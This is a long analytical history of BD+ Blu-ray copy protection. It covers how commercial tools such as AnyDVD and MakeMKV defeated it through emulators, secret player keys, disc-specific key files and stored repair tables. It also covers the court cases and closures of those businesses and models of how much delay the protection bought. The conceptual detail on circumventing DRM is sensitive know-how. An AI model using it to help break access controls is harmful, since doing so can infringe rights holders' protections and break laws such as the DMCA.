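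MakeMKV has its own version of the virtual machine but does not contain the player keys that the content code requires. It reads the data it needs from small key files called SVQ files. A key file works either on every BD+ disc released before a certain date or on a single disc.

MakeMKV's developers had a general key file but would not release it. When a customer challenged them about this in setarip_old's Doom9 forum thread *MakeMKV v.1.4.6 hidden significant problem* (2009), Mike Chen of MakeMKV replied that the general key "will work forever until it is released". He explained that all the keys come from licensed players. If MakeMKV published a general file, the licensing authority could tell which player the keys came from and revoke the keys, and new discs would then reject them.

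Revocation cannot stop a disc-specific file from working, because the file contains only what one disc's program needs and the program on a finished disc cannot change. The file also does not reveal where its contents came from. Chen said that the authority would know MakeMKV had a working key, but not which of the 65,529 unrevoked keys it was. That is seven fewer than 65,536 (2^16), so the authority had perhaps revoked seven keys by then.

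These files are tiny. The first collection was 672 bytes long, and Chen gave the size of one entry as 56 bytes, so it held 12 entries. In each entry, 16 bytes identify the disc and the other 40 hold all the keys and settings.

To get an entry for a new disc, a user sent the developers about 500 kB of its control files, which contained none of the film. The developers could then run the disc's program with their secret key and publish the resulting 40 bytes. Chen knew that the collection included two editions of *Quantum of Solace* and one of *Wolverine*, but not always which country's edition a file came from. The collection grew from 12 entries to 14 on the day of the discussion and later to about 50. From version 1.5.8, MakeMKV fetched the entries automatically, so after one owner had sent in a disc's files, later owners of the same disc might not notice that it needed special treatment.

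The forum member thought the arrangement grossly unfair because customers had to hand over data from discs they had bought and could not make the key files themselves. Chen replied that the reasons were purely technical and that releasing the general file would "burn a resource that is very hard to come by". The explanation is sound as far as revocation goes, but the arrangement also benefited the company, which sold licences, by keeping customers dependent on MakeMKV.

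Princeton CITP had described this tactic for AACS. It also worked on BD+ because, no matter how often the studios changed the content code, the code still relied on secret keys in the player.

CITP's method for tracing such an attacker might also have worked. The authority could have posed as a customer, sent MakeMKV the files from fake discs that only some of the unrevoked keys could run, and found the right key among 65,529 in 16 rounds. There is no account of anyone trying this, and the developers might have noticed something odd about the discs.

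### *Avatar* and the other tools of 2010

*Avatar* came out on Blu-ray in spring 2010 with another revision of BD+. SlySoft's release notes list it as a supported disc on 4 May. MakeMKV at first needed a separate key file for it, which users discussed that month in the forum thread *New BD+ as found in avatar*. MakeMKV soon merged the file into its main collection. Some people still could not copy the film. One reported that copying stopped partway through with an error about an incompatible format, and a customer with a paid licence got the same message on a Mac.

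By the end of 2010, buyers could also choose BD+ copying software from DVDFab, Pavtube and BlindWrite. This competition weakened the studios' position, because copying a new disc required only one of the products to work and no longer depended on SlySoft's staff.

IamTheRealMike concluded in July 2009 that "only full-time, for-profit professionals are able to consistently beat BD+". Several readers instead blamed a lack of interest. They said that few homes had a Blu-ray player in 2009 and that volunteers would appear when more people owned the discs. Another reader pointed out that programmers had broken the DVD's encryption in 1999, well before DVD reached its peak, and thought Blu-ray was much harder to break.

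Later events mostly support IamTheRealMike. The tools that could copy new BD+ discs over the next few years came from businesses, and volunteers did not catch up even as Blu-ray became more common. "Consistently" overstates the companies' success, given the locked films of 2009 and the trouble with *Avatar*. There is little evidence about how many people these companies employed, or whether those people worked full time.

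Chen's account suggests that the main difference may have been a business's ability to keep a key secret, rather than greater skill. Volunteers who develop a program in public have to publish everything it needs, including the player keys, which the authority can then revoke. SlySoft and MakeMKV also had paying customers who sent them data from every new disc. Because people could buy a working tool, programmers had less reason to write a free one.

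### Menus that expected an answer

Repairing the film did not always produce a working disc. On a protected disc, the Java program behind the menus can exchange messages with the content code. If the program gets no reply or the wrong one, it may stop and display a warning that the player needs new firmware. In October 2008, SlySoft was already working on ways to remove this warning.

On many older discs, the Java program contacted BD+ only once, before the film began, so a copying tool could remove that step without changing the rest of the menus. By late 2010, the program on newer discs communicated with BD+ throughout the film. In December 2010, a SlySoft developer explained that the instructions for contacting BD+ were mixed in with those that ran the menus, so removing the object that launched BD+ was no longer enough. The tool had to find the BD+ instructions and either remove them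 or supply the replies the Java program needed.

This added work for each disc, since a tool now had to handle two programs that depended on each other. But not all new releases used the technique. In January 2011, someone who owned Fox's *Machete* disc reported that the older, simpler method still got past the warning.

The technique inconvenienced people who wanted a complete copy of the disc with its menus, including owners who only wanted to watch it with unlicensed software. But someone who wanted to put the film online could save the repaired video without the Java program.

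### libbdplus and stored repair tables

VideoLAN released libbdplus, its free BD+ library, on 18 December 2013, five years after the Doom9 volunteers repaired their first film. Other media players can use the library instead of building their own BD+ support. VideoLAN ships it without keys and describes the project as being in its "starting phase".

Even when users supply the keys, libbdplus's virtual machine can run the programs of only a few early discs, according to *Blu-ray playback with libaacs & libbdplus* (candela, 2019). Candela, a Doom9 forum member, thought that completing it would be very difficult and would require programmers to take apart licensed players.

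Candela made the later discs easier to play by publishing a modified version of the library that could load a finished repair table from a file instead of running the content code.

Storing the table works because every copy from the same master has the same damage in the same places, and the studio cannot change a disc after selling it. A table that repairs one copy will therefore repair all of them, on any computer, for as long as the discs last. It doesn't matter how many checks the program made or how well its author disguised them, because they all took place before the table existed.

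The total effort the attackers need can be written as:

E + c × D

Here E is the work of building an emulator, D is the number of different programs on sale, and c is the extra work for each program. The formula does not include the number of copies sold or the number of people who want to copy the discs. The studios increased D by giving each master its own program. That would have been a serious obstacle if c had stayed at the eight weeks of late 2008, but SlySoft and MakeMKV reduced c to a few days or less for most discs.

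The three kinds of stored information differ in what they reveal and how long they last:

| | General key file | Disc-specific key file | Repair table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on | All BD+ discs up to a certain date | One disc | One disc and any others with identical damage |
| Usual size | Under 64 bytes | Under 64 bytes | 1 to 2 MB |
| Must the content code run? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect of revocation | Stops working on newer discs | None | None |
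| Clues to the source | Identifies the player | None, according to MakeMKV | May contain forensic marks |

Everyone who uses a stored table gets the same forensic marks, so a studio that finds a pirated copy can at best trace the player or emulator that produced the table.

Commercial tools had probably been reusing results for years. In June 2011 SlySoft added an online protection database to AnyDVD, and the same version processed BD+ discs faster. Candela believed that several unlicensed players used a more compact method: their emulator produced an encrypted table, and they stored only the keys to decrypt it. The size of MakeMKV's disc-specific files would be consistent with this method.

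Candela's collection had tables for at least 4,811 of the 5,051 BD+ discs then known, or about 95 percent. Allowing for uncatalogued discs, candela estimated the real coverage at 90 to 95 percent. The collection took up 1.5 GB, or about 310 kB per disc. This is well below the usual size of a single table, so many discs probably shared tables. To save space, candela assumed that all discs with the same AACS media key had the same repair table.

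Because everyone could use the same table, an error in it could affect them all. The only way to check a table was to play the disc and look for faults. In November 2019 a user reported that *The Phantom Menace* showed picture errors from about half an hour into the film. Candela supplied a different table, which seemed to fix them.

The tables could not replace the communication between BD+ and the menus. Because the content code was no longer running, the Java program got no response and displayed its firmware warning, so viewers had to play these discs without menus.

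The user with the faulty *Phantom Menace* table had seen the same errors when playing the disc in Leawo, a commercial player, and believed the tables had come from Leawo. If so, the free software could play nearly every BD+ disc only because a company had run the discs' programs first.

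## 2014–2026: court cases, closures and BD+ today

By 2011 SlySoft usually needed only days to deal with a new BD+ disc, and several rivals also sold copying tools. Rovi, formerly Macrovision, was selling off its security businesses, and on 1 July 2011 it sold BD+ to Irdeto, a software security subsidiary of the media group Naspers. Next TV's *Irdeto Acquires Blu-ray Security Unit From Rovi* gives the price as up to $25 million in cash, depending on milestones. Macrovision had paid $45 million plus warrants for BD+ less than four years earlier.

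Irdeto considered the BD+ it had bought "static" and broken, according to VideoNuze's *Irdeto Bolsters Blu-ray Security With BD+ Acquisition from Rovi*. Kocher had used the word "static" in 2004 for the kind of protection that BD+ was meant to replace. Since every master had carried its own content code for about two years, Irdeto probably meant that the programs were variations on one design and that attackers had learned it.

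Irdeto planned to merge BD+ with ActiveCloak, its protection system for online video, and to reconfigure the result for each film. Copyright and Technology's *Irdeto Acquires BD+ Technology from Rovi* (2011) adds that the company would use techniques from Cloakware, which it had bought in 2007, and expected to fix Blu-ray's security within a few months. A major Hollywood studio, which Irdeto would not name, had brokered the sale because it wanted this done.

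The same article doubted that anyone would pay for the improvement. Player makers were unlikely to accept higher licence fees, and Irdeto said only that it would get "something" if it succeeded. The designers of SPDC had wanted studios to choose and pay for their own protection, but eight years later it was still unclear who would pay for better BD+ programs.

Better disguise probably could not have solved the problem either. Cloakware specialised in hiding how a program works and what keys it contains, but emulators and stored repair tables worked whether or not anyone understood the program. By 2019, when candela counted them, few BD+ discs were still locked. According to VideoNuze, however, Irdeto aimed to protect films just after release, when they earn most of their money. The count does not establish whether Irdeto's programs gave the studios any extra weeks of protection.

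### A broken lock still counts in law

In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, even if the measure is weak. It also prohibits selling tools designed primarily for that purpose. Techdirt complained in *Ridiculously Broad Ruling Against DVD Ripper Software Has Court Allow Seizure* (2014) that the studios make copying a DVD illegal simply by putting weak protection on it.

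In August 2017 a federal appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction that Disney and other studios had won against VidAngel, a company that streamed films it had copied from DVDs and Blu-ray discs. According to Stanford's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. VidAngel, Inc* (2017), the court found that VidAngel had likely violated the DMCA and rejected its fair use defence.

A protection system can be the basis for a lawsuit long after programmers have defeated it. BD+ added little to the legal case against copying tools, because almost every commercial Blu-ray film already had AACS, and a tool that removed BD+ had to remove AACS too. AACS LA brought both of the main cases against the makers of these tools.

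The ban also covers people who copy discs they own, unless the US Copyright Office grants an exemption. The streaming service Funimation closed in April 2024, and its customers lost the digital copies that had come with their discs. Van der Sar describes a petition to let disc owners make replacements for personal use in *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content*. Legouge (2026) covered the petition in early November in *Crunchyroll a fait disparaître leurs copies numériques*, and opponents have until February to object.

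### The orders against DVDFab

DVDFab is a Chinese product that copies DVDs and Blu-ray discs. AACS LA sued its makers in a federal court in New York for selling tools that bypass AACS, in violation of the DMCA. In its complaint, AACS LA quoted DVDFab's advertising, which promised to remove all Blu-ray copy protections. That would include BD+, but AACS LA based its case on AACS, its own system.

DVDFab did not respond, and in March 2014 Judge Vernon Broderick granted a preliminary injunction by default. He ordered the company to stop using its website, domain names and social media accounts. He also ordered domain registries, which were not parties to the case, to disable DVDFab's domains. Techdirt thought this went far beyond an ordinary injunction. The order also covered the company's money at PayPal, Visa and MasterCard.

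The company then appeared in court under the name Feng Tao and asked the judge to cancel the injunction or limit it to the United States. It argued that US copyright law does not apply abroad and promised to stop doing business with American customers. AACS LA answered with evidence that Americans could still get the software through new websites and under new product names.

TorrentFreak's *U.S. Court Extends Global Shutdown of DVD Ripping Software* (2015) reports that Broderick found Tao's explanations "simply not credible". In March 2015 he extended the order to nine more domain names, leaving out two others because AACS LA had not shown clearly enough who ran them. He wrote that he had not meant to prohibit conduct entirely outside the United States, but that DVDFab's persistence had convinced him that no narrower order would work.

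Within days of the first order, Digital Digest reported that some other companies had discontinued their DVD and Blu-ray copying products. The injunction apparently reduced the choice of tools for a while by frightening off more cautious sellers. DVDFab, its target, was still in business in February 2016, almost two years after the order.

### The conviction in Antigua

SlySoft was registered in Antigua, where the Copyright Act of 2003 made circumvention a criminal offence. The country still looked like a safe place for such a company because it had won a trade dispute with the United States over online gambling, and the World Trade Organization had allowed it to recover its losses by disregarding American copyrights.

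AACS LA used that provision against SlySoft's owner, Giancarlo Bettini. Digital Digest's *Slysoft Owner Found Criminally Guilty For Making Blu-ray Ripper* (April 2014) reported that a court had found him guilty on six charges. The charges concerned software for breaking the protection on video discs, and AACS LA had complained on behalf of AACS, not BD+. The court fined Bettini $5,000 per offence, $30,000 in all, with six months in prison for each fine he failed to pay.

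CIO's *Blu-ray cracking software makers are giving up* gives the total as $11,000. The difference is probably due to currency, because 30,000 Eastern Caribbean dollars, which Antigua uses, are worth about 11,100 US dollars.

Bettini appealed, which put the sentence on hold, and SlySoft kept selling AnyDVD. The fine was small for a company that had sold tens of thousands of copies of a program costing about €79.

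### SlySoft closes and RedFox opens

In February 2016 AACS LA asked the United States Trade Representative to put Antigua on the Priority Watch List, which names countries that the US government accuses of protecting copyright poorly. Later that month SlySoft's website went blank, then displayed a short statement saying that "recent regulatory requirements" had forced the company to stop operating.

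TorrentFreak's *Popular Blu-Ray Ripping Software Shuts Down Following Legal Pressure* reported that AACS LA's request had probably contributed to SlySoft's closure, but found no confirmation. A SlySoft employee called Tom wrote on the company's forum that SlySoft had been under pressure for years. Digital Digest's *Popular Blu-ray Ripping Tools Calls It Quits* quotes him listing Websheriff, Irdeto, the US Department of Justice and AACS LA as those responsible. Irdeto owned BD+, and its place on the list suggests it played some part, though it also protected cable and online video and may have had other reasons to pursue SlySoft.

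The AnyDVD shutdown alarmed members of several release groups, which compete to publish pirated films. They told TorrentFreak that almost everyone in their field used the software. One member estimated in *Pirate Groups Fear Release Delays After AnyDVD Shutdown* that rival tools usually took two or three months longer to support discs with updated AACS. None of those quoted mentioned BD+, so by 2016 release groups seem to have worried more about the studios' new AACS keys than about their new BD+ programs.

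The predicted shortage did not have time to develop, because SlySoft's former developers released a new version of AnyDVD little more than a week after the closure. They now used the name RedFox and an address in Belize. According to TorrentFreak's *AnyDVD is Back But Don’t Call Us Pirates, Developer Says*, the new version supported new discs and accepted customers' existing licences. The developers had always worked from several countries, and they still had access to the company's most important servers. The legal campaign had closed the company in Antigua, but the emulator, the disc database and the people who knew how to maintain them were elsewhere.

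From May 2016, RedFox required customers to buy new licences, even those who had bought lifetime updates from SlySoft.

A RedFox developer called Peer told TorrentFreak that pirates had been a very small share of AnyDVD's users, and that SlySoft would gladly have done without them. He also argued that AACS LA had to fight tools like AnyDVD to justify the fee it collected on every Blu-ray disc, whether or not it could stop piracy. Peer had an obvious interest in making both claims. The release groups' remarks are compatible with the first, since a few groups can supply millions of people with films and still be a tiny share of a program's customers.

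Legal pressure may have had more effect on the next format, Ultra HD Blu-ray. In the week SlySoft closed, DVDFab's makers announced that they would not circumvent AACS 2.0, the new version of AACS used on Ultra HD discs. For a time, therefore, fewer companies were working on copying tools for Ultra HD discs than for ordinary Blu-ray discs.

### RedFox disappears

RedFox lasted eight years, until its website and mail server became unreachable in early June 2024. In *RedFox AnyStream and AnyDVD potentially shutdown*, Ink reposted a TorrentFreak article that traced the failure to the removal of the site's address records on 6 June. There was no sign of a lawsuit, seizure or other enforcement, and the developers gave no explanation. There is no reason to connect the closure with BD+ in particular.

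The article noted that a competitor, StreamFab, was gaining users. StreamFab copies films from streaming services, as RedFox's other main product, AnyStream, had done, so its growth is not evidence about the supply of tools for discs. At least one disc tool, MakeMKV, remained available, and its developer was still maintaining it in August 2026. In *MakeMKV Down?*, written for a company that sells a competing program, Hwung (2026) found that parts of the MakeMKV website had been out of order since July but found no evidence of a legal takedown.

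Both interruptions exposed a weakness in the Blu-ray tools, which had become services that depended on their makers to process each new disc and distribute the results. Anyone with a copy of a finished program such as DeCSS could keep using it without a company's support. When a Blu-ray service closes, its customers can usually still copy the discs it has already processed, but they need another supplier for later ones. This dependence gave the courts a target they had lacked with DVD, although no closure removed every supplier at once.

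### Is BD+ still in use?

In 2019, candela knew of about 5,000 BD+ discs. That total covers twelve years of releases and counts regional editions separately, so it is a poor guide to how many new films had BD+ by then.

It is uncertain which studios have dropped BD+ and when. A studio could leave it off its next disc without telling anyone, and buyers would not notice, because Blu-ray players play discs with or without it.

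In July 2026 BD+ Technologies was still offering licences. Its website also listed separate documents for BD+2: an agreement for player makers, another for studios, and specifications with their own rules for keys and tests. The site did not explain what BD+2 was, and only registered users could see the names of licensees.

The list shows that BD+2 has "Eligible Code Developers", the BD+ term for companies that write content code, so it probably still relies on programs carried on discs. Player makers have to sign a new agreement and pass new tests, which suggests that BD+2 requires changes to the player, not just a better program for the old virtual machine. If so, it shows a limit of renewability, because a studio can replace the program on its next disc but not the virtual machine in players already sold.

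BD+2 may have been intended for Ultra HD Blu-ray, which appeared in 2016 and needed new players anyway. According to reports, the first Ultra HD discs use AACS 2.0 copy protection, but it remains unclear whether any also carry a form of BD+.

The original BD+ will remain in use after studios stop putting it on new films. Smith explains in *Ultra HD Blu-ray Format Video Characteristics* that Ultra HD players must also play ordinary Blu-ray discs. Thousands of those discs need a virtual machine to repair the film, so manufacturers presumably have to keep building one into new players, which the discs' owners depend on more than the studios do.

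### Title diversity after BD+

The idea of protecting each film differently survived in the studios' requirements for other formats. In September 2013 MovieLabs, a technology company that the major Hollywood studios set up, published its Specification for Enhanced Content Protection for Ultra HD films and films released early to home viewers. One of its recommendations is title diversity. Copyright and Technology's *MovieLabs Releases Best Practices for Video Content Protection* (2013) explains that this means ensuring a hack for one title will not necessarily work on another. Independent Security Evaluators had predicted in 2005 that SPDC would have much the same effect.

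The specification also calls for code diversity, so that a hack for one device may fail on another, and for ways to revoke devices and renew the protection. Copyright and Technology called it a wish list with far too little detail for an engineer to build a system from. The specification includes title diversity as a goal but does not require a virtual machine or a program delivered with each film.

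MovieLabs' *Distribution Technology* still lists title diversity among the specification's practices. The specification's latest version, 1.4, dates from August 2024 and adds advice for video service operators. MovieLabs (2024) states that the industry has widely implemented the specification, but companies can satisfy the same recommendation in very different ways.

Law Insider's *Title Diversity Sample Clauses* reproduces a licence clause in which "title diversity" can require very little. A device that records or pauses films must encrypt them with at least 128-bit AES, tie them to itself, and change the manner of encryption for every recording, for example by choosing a new key. AACS already used a different title key for each film, and that had not been enough. A manufacturer could comply while running the same security program for every title.

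## Whether BD+ held out longer than fixed keys

AACS gave each film its own title key, and BD+ eventually gave each master its own program. Whether the programs protected films for longer than the keys depends on the standard for success. BD+ failed if it was meant to keep films off the internet altogether. Independent Security Evaluators had set a lower standard, which was to protect each film for its first few weeks. By that standard, BD+ succeeded to the extent that nobody could copy new films while people were still buying them.

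In January 2007, researchers at Princeton CITP put a similar idea into financial terms, defining the marginal value of protection as the revenue studios would earn if nobody could defeat AACS, minus the revenue they would earn if AACS had no effect. The more of this amount the studios keep, the better the system is doing. The amount can be negative, because protection also puts off honest buyers. The researchers could not watch their own HD DVDs on their computers because AACS did not accept their video cards. The owners whose Samsung players froze in October 2007 should be counted against BD+ in the same way.

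Nobody has published the sales figures needed to do this calculation for BD+, and even the crack dates are incomplete. In a November 2008 Slashdot discussion, IamTheRealMike wanted a chart showing when each Blu-ray title was cracked, but doubted that the information was public.

### The known lags

| Discs | Lag begins | Lag ends | Lag | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First BD+ discs, copied with BD+ still in place | 2 October 2007 | 7 November 2007 | 36 days | Dates are firm, but the copies needed PowerDVD |
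| First BD+ discs, BD+ removed | 2 October 2007 | 19 March 2008 | 169 days | SlySoft may have held its tool back for three months |
| *Hitman* | By 19 March 2008 | 26 March 2008 | At least 7 days | Start date unknown |
| *Jumper* | 10 June 2008 | 17 June 2008 | 7 days | Dates are firm |
| Discs with the programs of November 2008 | About 1 November 2008 | 28–31 December 2008 | About 8 weeks for the earliest | Start date approximate |
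| *Australia* | 13 February 2009 | 19 March 2009 | 34 days | Starts when users found the new code, which may not be the release date |
| The 19 films locked on 1 July 2009 | Unknown | Mostly 17–24 July 2009, probably | At least 16 days for those films | SlySoft never listed them |
| Most other discs from spring 2009 | Varies | Varies | Usually a few days | No disc-by-disc record |

The table makes BD+ look stronger than it was, because the press rarely reported on discs that SlySoft cracked in two days. The lags also measure the time until a tool became public, and someone with a private tool could have put a film online earlier.

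Only the first discs with the new programs were protected for the full eight weeks at the end of 2008. A film released on 16 December would have been open to copying by 31 December, after 15 days. If studios had spread their releases evenly over the eight weeks, the average lag would have been four weeks. The studios had at least given SlySoft no break between revisions. On 31 October 2008, CDRLabs listed a version of AnyDVD that supported a new revision of BD+, just as discs with the next revision were arriving.

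### A score for delay

There is no established way to turn such lags into a single figure. The following score is an improvised one and does not come from any published work. It takes a sales window of W days, divides each title's lag by W, and averages the results. A lag longer than the window counts as the whole window:

score = average of min(lag, W) / W

Suppose the window is 56 days and three films have lags of 34, 5 and 0 days. Their scores are 61, 9 and 0 percent, which average about 23 percent. The window is an assumption, and a shorter one would give BD+ a higher score.

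With the same window, discs released at even intervals during the eight-week round of 2008 would score 50 percent. A studio whose discs all lasted five days would score 9 percent. If one disc in ten lasted 34 days and the rest five, the score would rise only to 14 percent. So after spring 2009, BD+ depended heavily on the occasional program that stopped SlySoft for weeks.

This score treats every day in the window as equally valuable. Princeton CITP assumed instead that the value of protecting a disc is highest on the day of release and then declines exponentially. If L is the time constant of that decline, in days, a lag of t days saves this fraction of the value:

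1 − e^(−t/L)

In Princeton's model, attackers break a new player every C days on average, but at unpredictable times. Averaged over these waiting times, the fraction of value saved is C/(C + L). The full model, in which each side plays its best strategy, gives approximately the same result. If C equals L, the studios keep half of the value. The researchers guessed that C would be a matter of weeks and L months, which was bad news for AACS.

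A reader of the post thought L was shorter, perhaps two or three weeks, because no title in Billboard's top ten DVDs had been on the chart for more than five. Another reader replied that a disc's commercial life lasted roughly until the film appeared on television. The disagreement matters for BD+ because a lag of a few days is worth much more if most sales take place in the first month.

### Fixed keys by the same standard

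CSS, the DVD scheme, lasted much longer than BD+ before it was first broken. DVD players had been on sale for more than two years when DeCSS appeared in 1999, so many early films went through their whole sales window before a public tool could copy them. After that, every new DVD could be copied as soon as it was released. According to Scientific American, protecting films then fell to laws such as the DMCA.

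AACS was designed to recover from leaks, and its first real test came in 2007. Early that year an anonymous programmer called Muslix released BackupHDDVD, which could decrypt a film only if the user already had its title key, as Princeton CITP's *AACS Decryption Code Released* (2007) explains. In February Arnezami, another member of the Doom9 forum, published a processing key, an intermediate key that a player uses to obtain the media key. In *More AACS Cracking* (2007), Schneier passed on a report that this processing key gave access to every Blu-ray and HD DVD disc, and wrote that the recovery mechanisms were still unproven.

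One key could do so much damage because all the discs used the same set of processing keys. Princeton CITP pointed out that AACS LA could have used different sets on different discs. Arnezami would then have had to extract and publish many keys, and each would have revealed more about which player they came from. The single key had already narrowed the source to about 0.2 percent of possible players.

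AACS LA could not reject the leaked keys at once without stopping paying customers from playing new discs. In April it announced replacements for some PC players, including WinDVD, according to Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007). The first discs to reject the old keys were due in shops on 22 May, three months after the first player key leaked. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) attributes part of the delay to the licence, which entitled manufacturers to ninety days' notice before AACS LA blacklisted their keys.

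Customers who got the new discs early confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked. On 17 May, five days before the official release, SlySoft updated AnyDVD to copy the discs. SlySoft had apparently taken a key from another player and kept it secret until AACS LA had blacklisted the leaked ones. TV Technology's *Latest AACS copy protection for HD home video already cracked* relayed a report that the updated AnyDVD worked on an early copy of the *Matrix* trilogy.

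These discs therefore had a lag of zero. AACS LA could identify the player SlySoft had used, but it had to give another ninety days' notice before blacklisting that player too. Princeton CITP estimated that even with a shorter notice period, making and shipping revised discs would take at least several weeks.

Later AACS updates had mixed results. According to VideoHelp's copy of the release notes, SlySoft added support for some discs with the fourth version of the media key block on 28 October 2007 and for all of them by 12 November. In April 2008 it added support for the seventh version more than two weeks before the first discs using it were due.

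AACS could fail so quickly because an attacker who had stockpiled a spare player key could be ready for a disc before seeing it. A BD+ emulator gave the same head start only until a new program required something the emulator didn't already handle. The attacker then needed data from the disc itself, which SlySoft usually got from a customer who had bought the film. A new BD+ program could therefore gain the studio at least a few days, and the studio could put it on the next disc pressed. SlySoft encountered five revisions between March and November 2008, more than a ninety-day cycle would have allowed.

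### What the extra days were worth

There is no comparable study of Blu-ray sales, but William Volckmann has studied how cracks affect sales of PC games that use Denuvo, a protection system that attackers typically defeat some time after release. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports that he examined 86 games released on the online game shop Steam between September 2014 and December 2022. A game cracked in its first week earned about 20 percent less than it would have with Denuvo intact. The loss was about 5 percent for a crack after six weeks and close to zero for one after twelve.

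These losses fit Princeton's exponential decline fairly well. A fall from 20 to 5 percent over five or six weeks implies an L of 25 to 30 days, which is closer to the reader's guess than to the researchers'. If L is 28 days, the three films with lags of 34, 5 and 0 days keep 70, 16 and 0 percent of the value of protection, an average of 29 percent. If an immediate break would cost a film 20 percent of its revenue, the 34-day lag would save about 14 percent of revenue and the five-day lag about 3 percent.

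The smaller figure is doubtful because Volckmann's results, as reported, group all first-week cracks together, so they do not show whether a crack on the fifth day does less harm than one on the first.

Volckmann did not have sales data, so he used Steam reviews and player counts instead, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. He relied on the time it takes to crack Denuvo being random, according to a passage quoted by TweakTown. If attackers chose the most popular games first, games cracked early might differ from the rest in ways that also affect their sales.

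The results probably overstate what BD+ could save. Someone who wants a pirated copy of a Denuvo game usually has to wait for the crack, but a film may be copied from a DVD released the same day. In 2008, a Slashdot reader objected that if early copying destroyed sales, DVD sales should have fallen to almost nothing. They hadn't, but sales could have stayed healthy even if copying had reduced them by 20 percent. Another reader said some people would buy more discs after a crack, because they could then play them on Linux or make backups.

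Volckmann saw little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, partly because players dislike its technical side effects, according to Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*. A game publisher can remove Denuvo with an update, but a studio cannot remove BD+ from a disc it has sold, so the owner still has to put up with slow loading or playback faults years after the protection has stopped bringing in revenue.

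### Two readings of the record

On a favourable reading, BD+ worked because each new program forced attackers to do more work, until only professionals had the resources to continue. The Doom9 volunteers never got past the programs of winter 2008. AnandTech observed that VLC could play protected DVDs without trouble, while open-source software still could not offer the full Blu-ray experience.

However, AACS had already started to exclude the amateurs. In May 2007, more than four months before the first BD+ disc, a reader of Princeton CITP's post noted that a public effort on Doom9 had found the first processing key, but only a secretive company had broken the revised discs. AnandTech's comparison covers Blu-ray as a whole, so it does not separate the effect of BD+ from that of AACS. BD+ must have added to the difficulty, since amateurs with the right AACS keys would still have had a damaged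 film.

A less favourable reading is that BD+ created a paying market for ripping software without keeping films from pirates. BetaNews believed that people mostly used AnyDVD harmlessly, to protect discs they had paid for, and that their custom made breaking BD+ a viable business. On this view, the studios' honest customers were in effect paying for the attack. Pirates needed only one good copy of each film. In the discussion of the 19 locked films in July 2009, a reader of IamTheRealMike's post said that copies of Blu-ray films were easy to find online, often compressed to fit on a DVD, but did not say whether these included any of the 19.

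Both readings can be right, because they concern different kinds of copying. If several attackers work on a film independently, and take t1, t2, ... tn days, the first copy can appear online after

min(t1, t2, ... tn)

days. Driving out the slower attackers does not change this number. The Doom9 volunteers were slower than SlySoft in every round on record, so their departure probably did nothing to delay pirated films. It mattered more to people who wanted to copy their own discs, who had to buy a program and later a subscription instead of using free software. BD+ thus put most of its burden on household copying, although Cryptography Research had said in 2004 that it would rather pursue professional pirates.

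### The predictions of 2005

The lags show that Independent Security Evaluators were right to predict that the protection would be temporary. Volckmann's results support their view that the first weeks matter most, at least for games. But SlySoft had reused its emulator, which disproved their claim that attackers would have to start again with each film.

The evaluators made a more accurate prediction in a less prominent passage. They expected that if a program used values based on keys held only in genuine players, even an attacker who watched it run would learn how it worked "at best" in stages. This describes 2009 fairly well, when SlySoft was adding support for one edition after another. The evaluators had not foreseen that such gradual progress could be good enough for an attacker with paying customers.

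The evaluators had also expected that new programs could stop an imperfect emulator, and new programs did stop SlySoft's in November 2008 and again in summer 2009. But SlySoft improved the emulator and then copied the discs that had stopped it. The emulator didn't need to be perfect because it only had to work on the discs in the shops.

### The fixed keys inside BD+

BD+ added renewable code to fixed keys but never replaced the keys. A player's BD+ keys came from the factory, like its AACS keys. The 2005 draft connected the two systems directly. While deriving the AACS keys, the player notified the content code, and a trap gave the code information about the device keys without revealing them. The code could use this information in its calculations, including those for forensic marks.

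Checks based on a player's keys were the hardest to imitate, because even a well-written emulator cannot produce a missing secret key. VideoLAN's free library therefore cannot decode a protected film without keys from elsewhere.

An attacker with a player's keys had passed the hardest part of the test. The studio could then ask the licensing authority to revoke the keys, although MakeMKV had found a way round that. It could instead test something else, such as the contents of the player's memory, and hope the attacker would take a long time to find the right answer.

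BD+ contributed this second option. An attacker with a valid player key could open a new disc immediately if it used AACS alone, but might have to wait days or weeks before the emulator passed if it also used BD+. The lags in the table therefore measure the combined effect of keys and code, and we can infer little from them about how well code would do without secret keys in the player.

### Would a ban on PC players have worked?

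No solid source supports the claim that BD+ discs would have stayed safe if the studios had barred them from PC players. In 2008, IamTheRealMike suggested on Slashdot only that a ban would make attacks much harder.

The early attacks support that version. Analysts took the first AACS keys from PC software, and SlySoft's first BD+ copies needed PowerDVD to play. A reader of Princeton CITP's post guessed that breaking the first unit of a hardware model would cost at least a hundred times as much as breaking a PC player.

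However, the same reader expected later units of that model to be relatively easy. That is the device-class compromise BD+ was meant to deal with. The Samsung firmware extract and Stephen Tomkinson's attack showed that living-room players could be broken into, although neither is known to have exposed BD+ keys. An attacker who obtained one hardware player's keys and memory contents could have made an emulator pose as that model. The ban would then no longer have helped, and the studio would have had to decide whether to restrict a player in thousands of homes.

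No studio is known to have tried a ban, so there is no direct evidence of how long one would have lasted. A ban would also have been expensive. If it cost a tenth of sales, as IamTheRealMike supposed, even a ban that worked perfectly would have paid for itself only if piracy would otherwise have done more than half as much damage as in Volckmann's worst case.

A less disruptive option was to reject only outdated versions of a PC player. In a comment on his July 2009 post, IamTheRealMike wrote that BD+ programs examined a player closely only if it was known to be compromised, and stopped doing so once its maker had released a secure version. Owners could then download the update and watch the film, while attackers had to study the new version. AACS LA had similarly replaced vulnerable PC players in spring 2007, but SlySoft had used a key from a different player.

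## What the record implies for updatable security on AI chips

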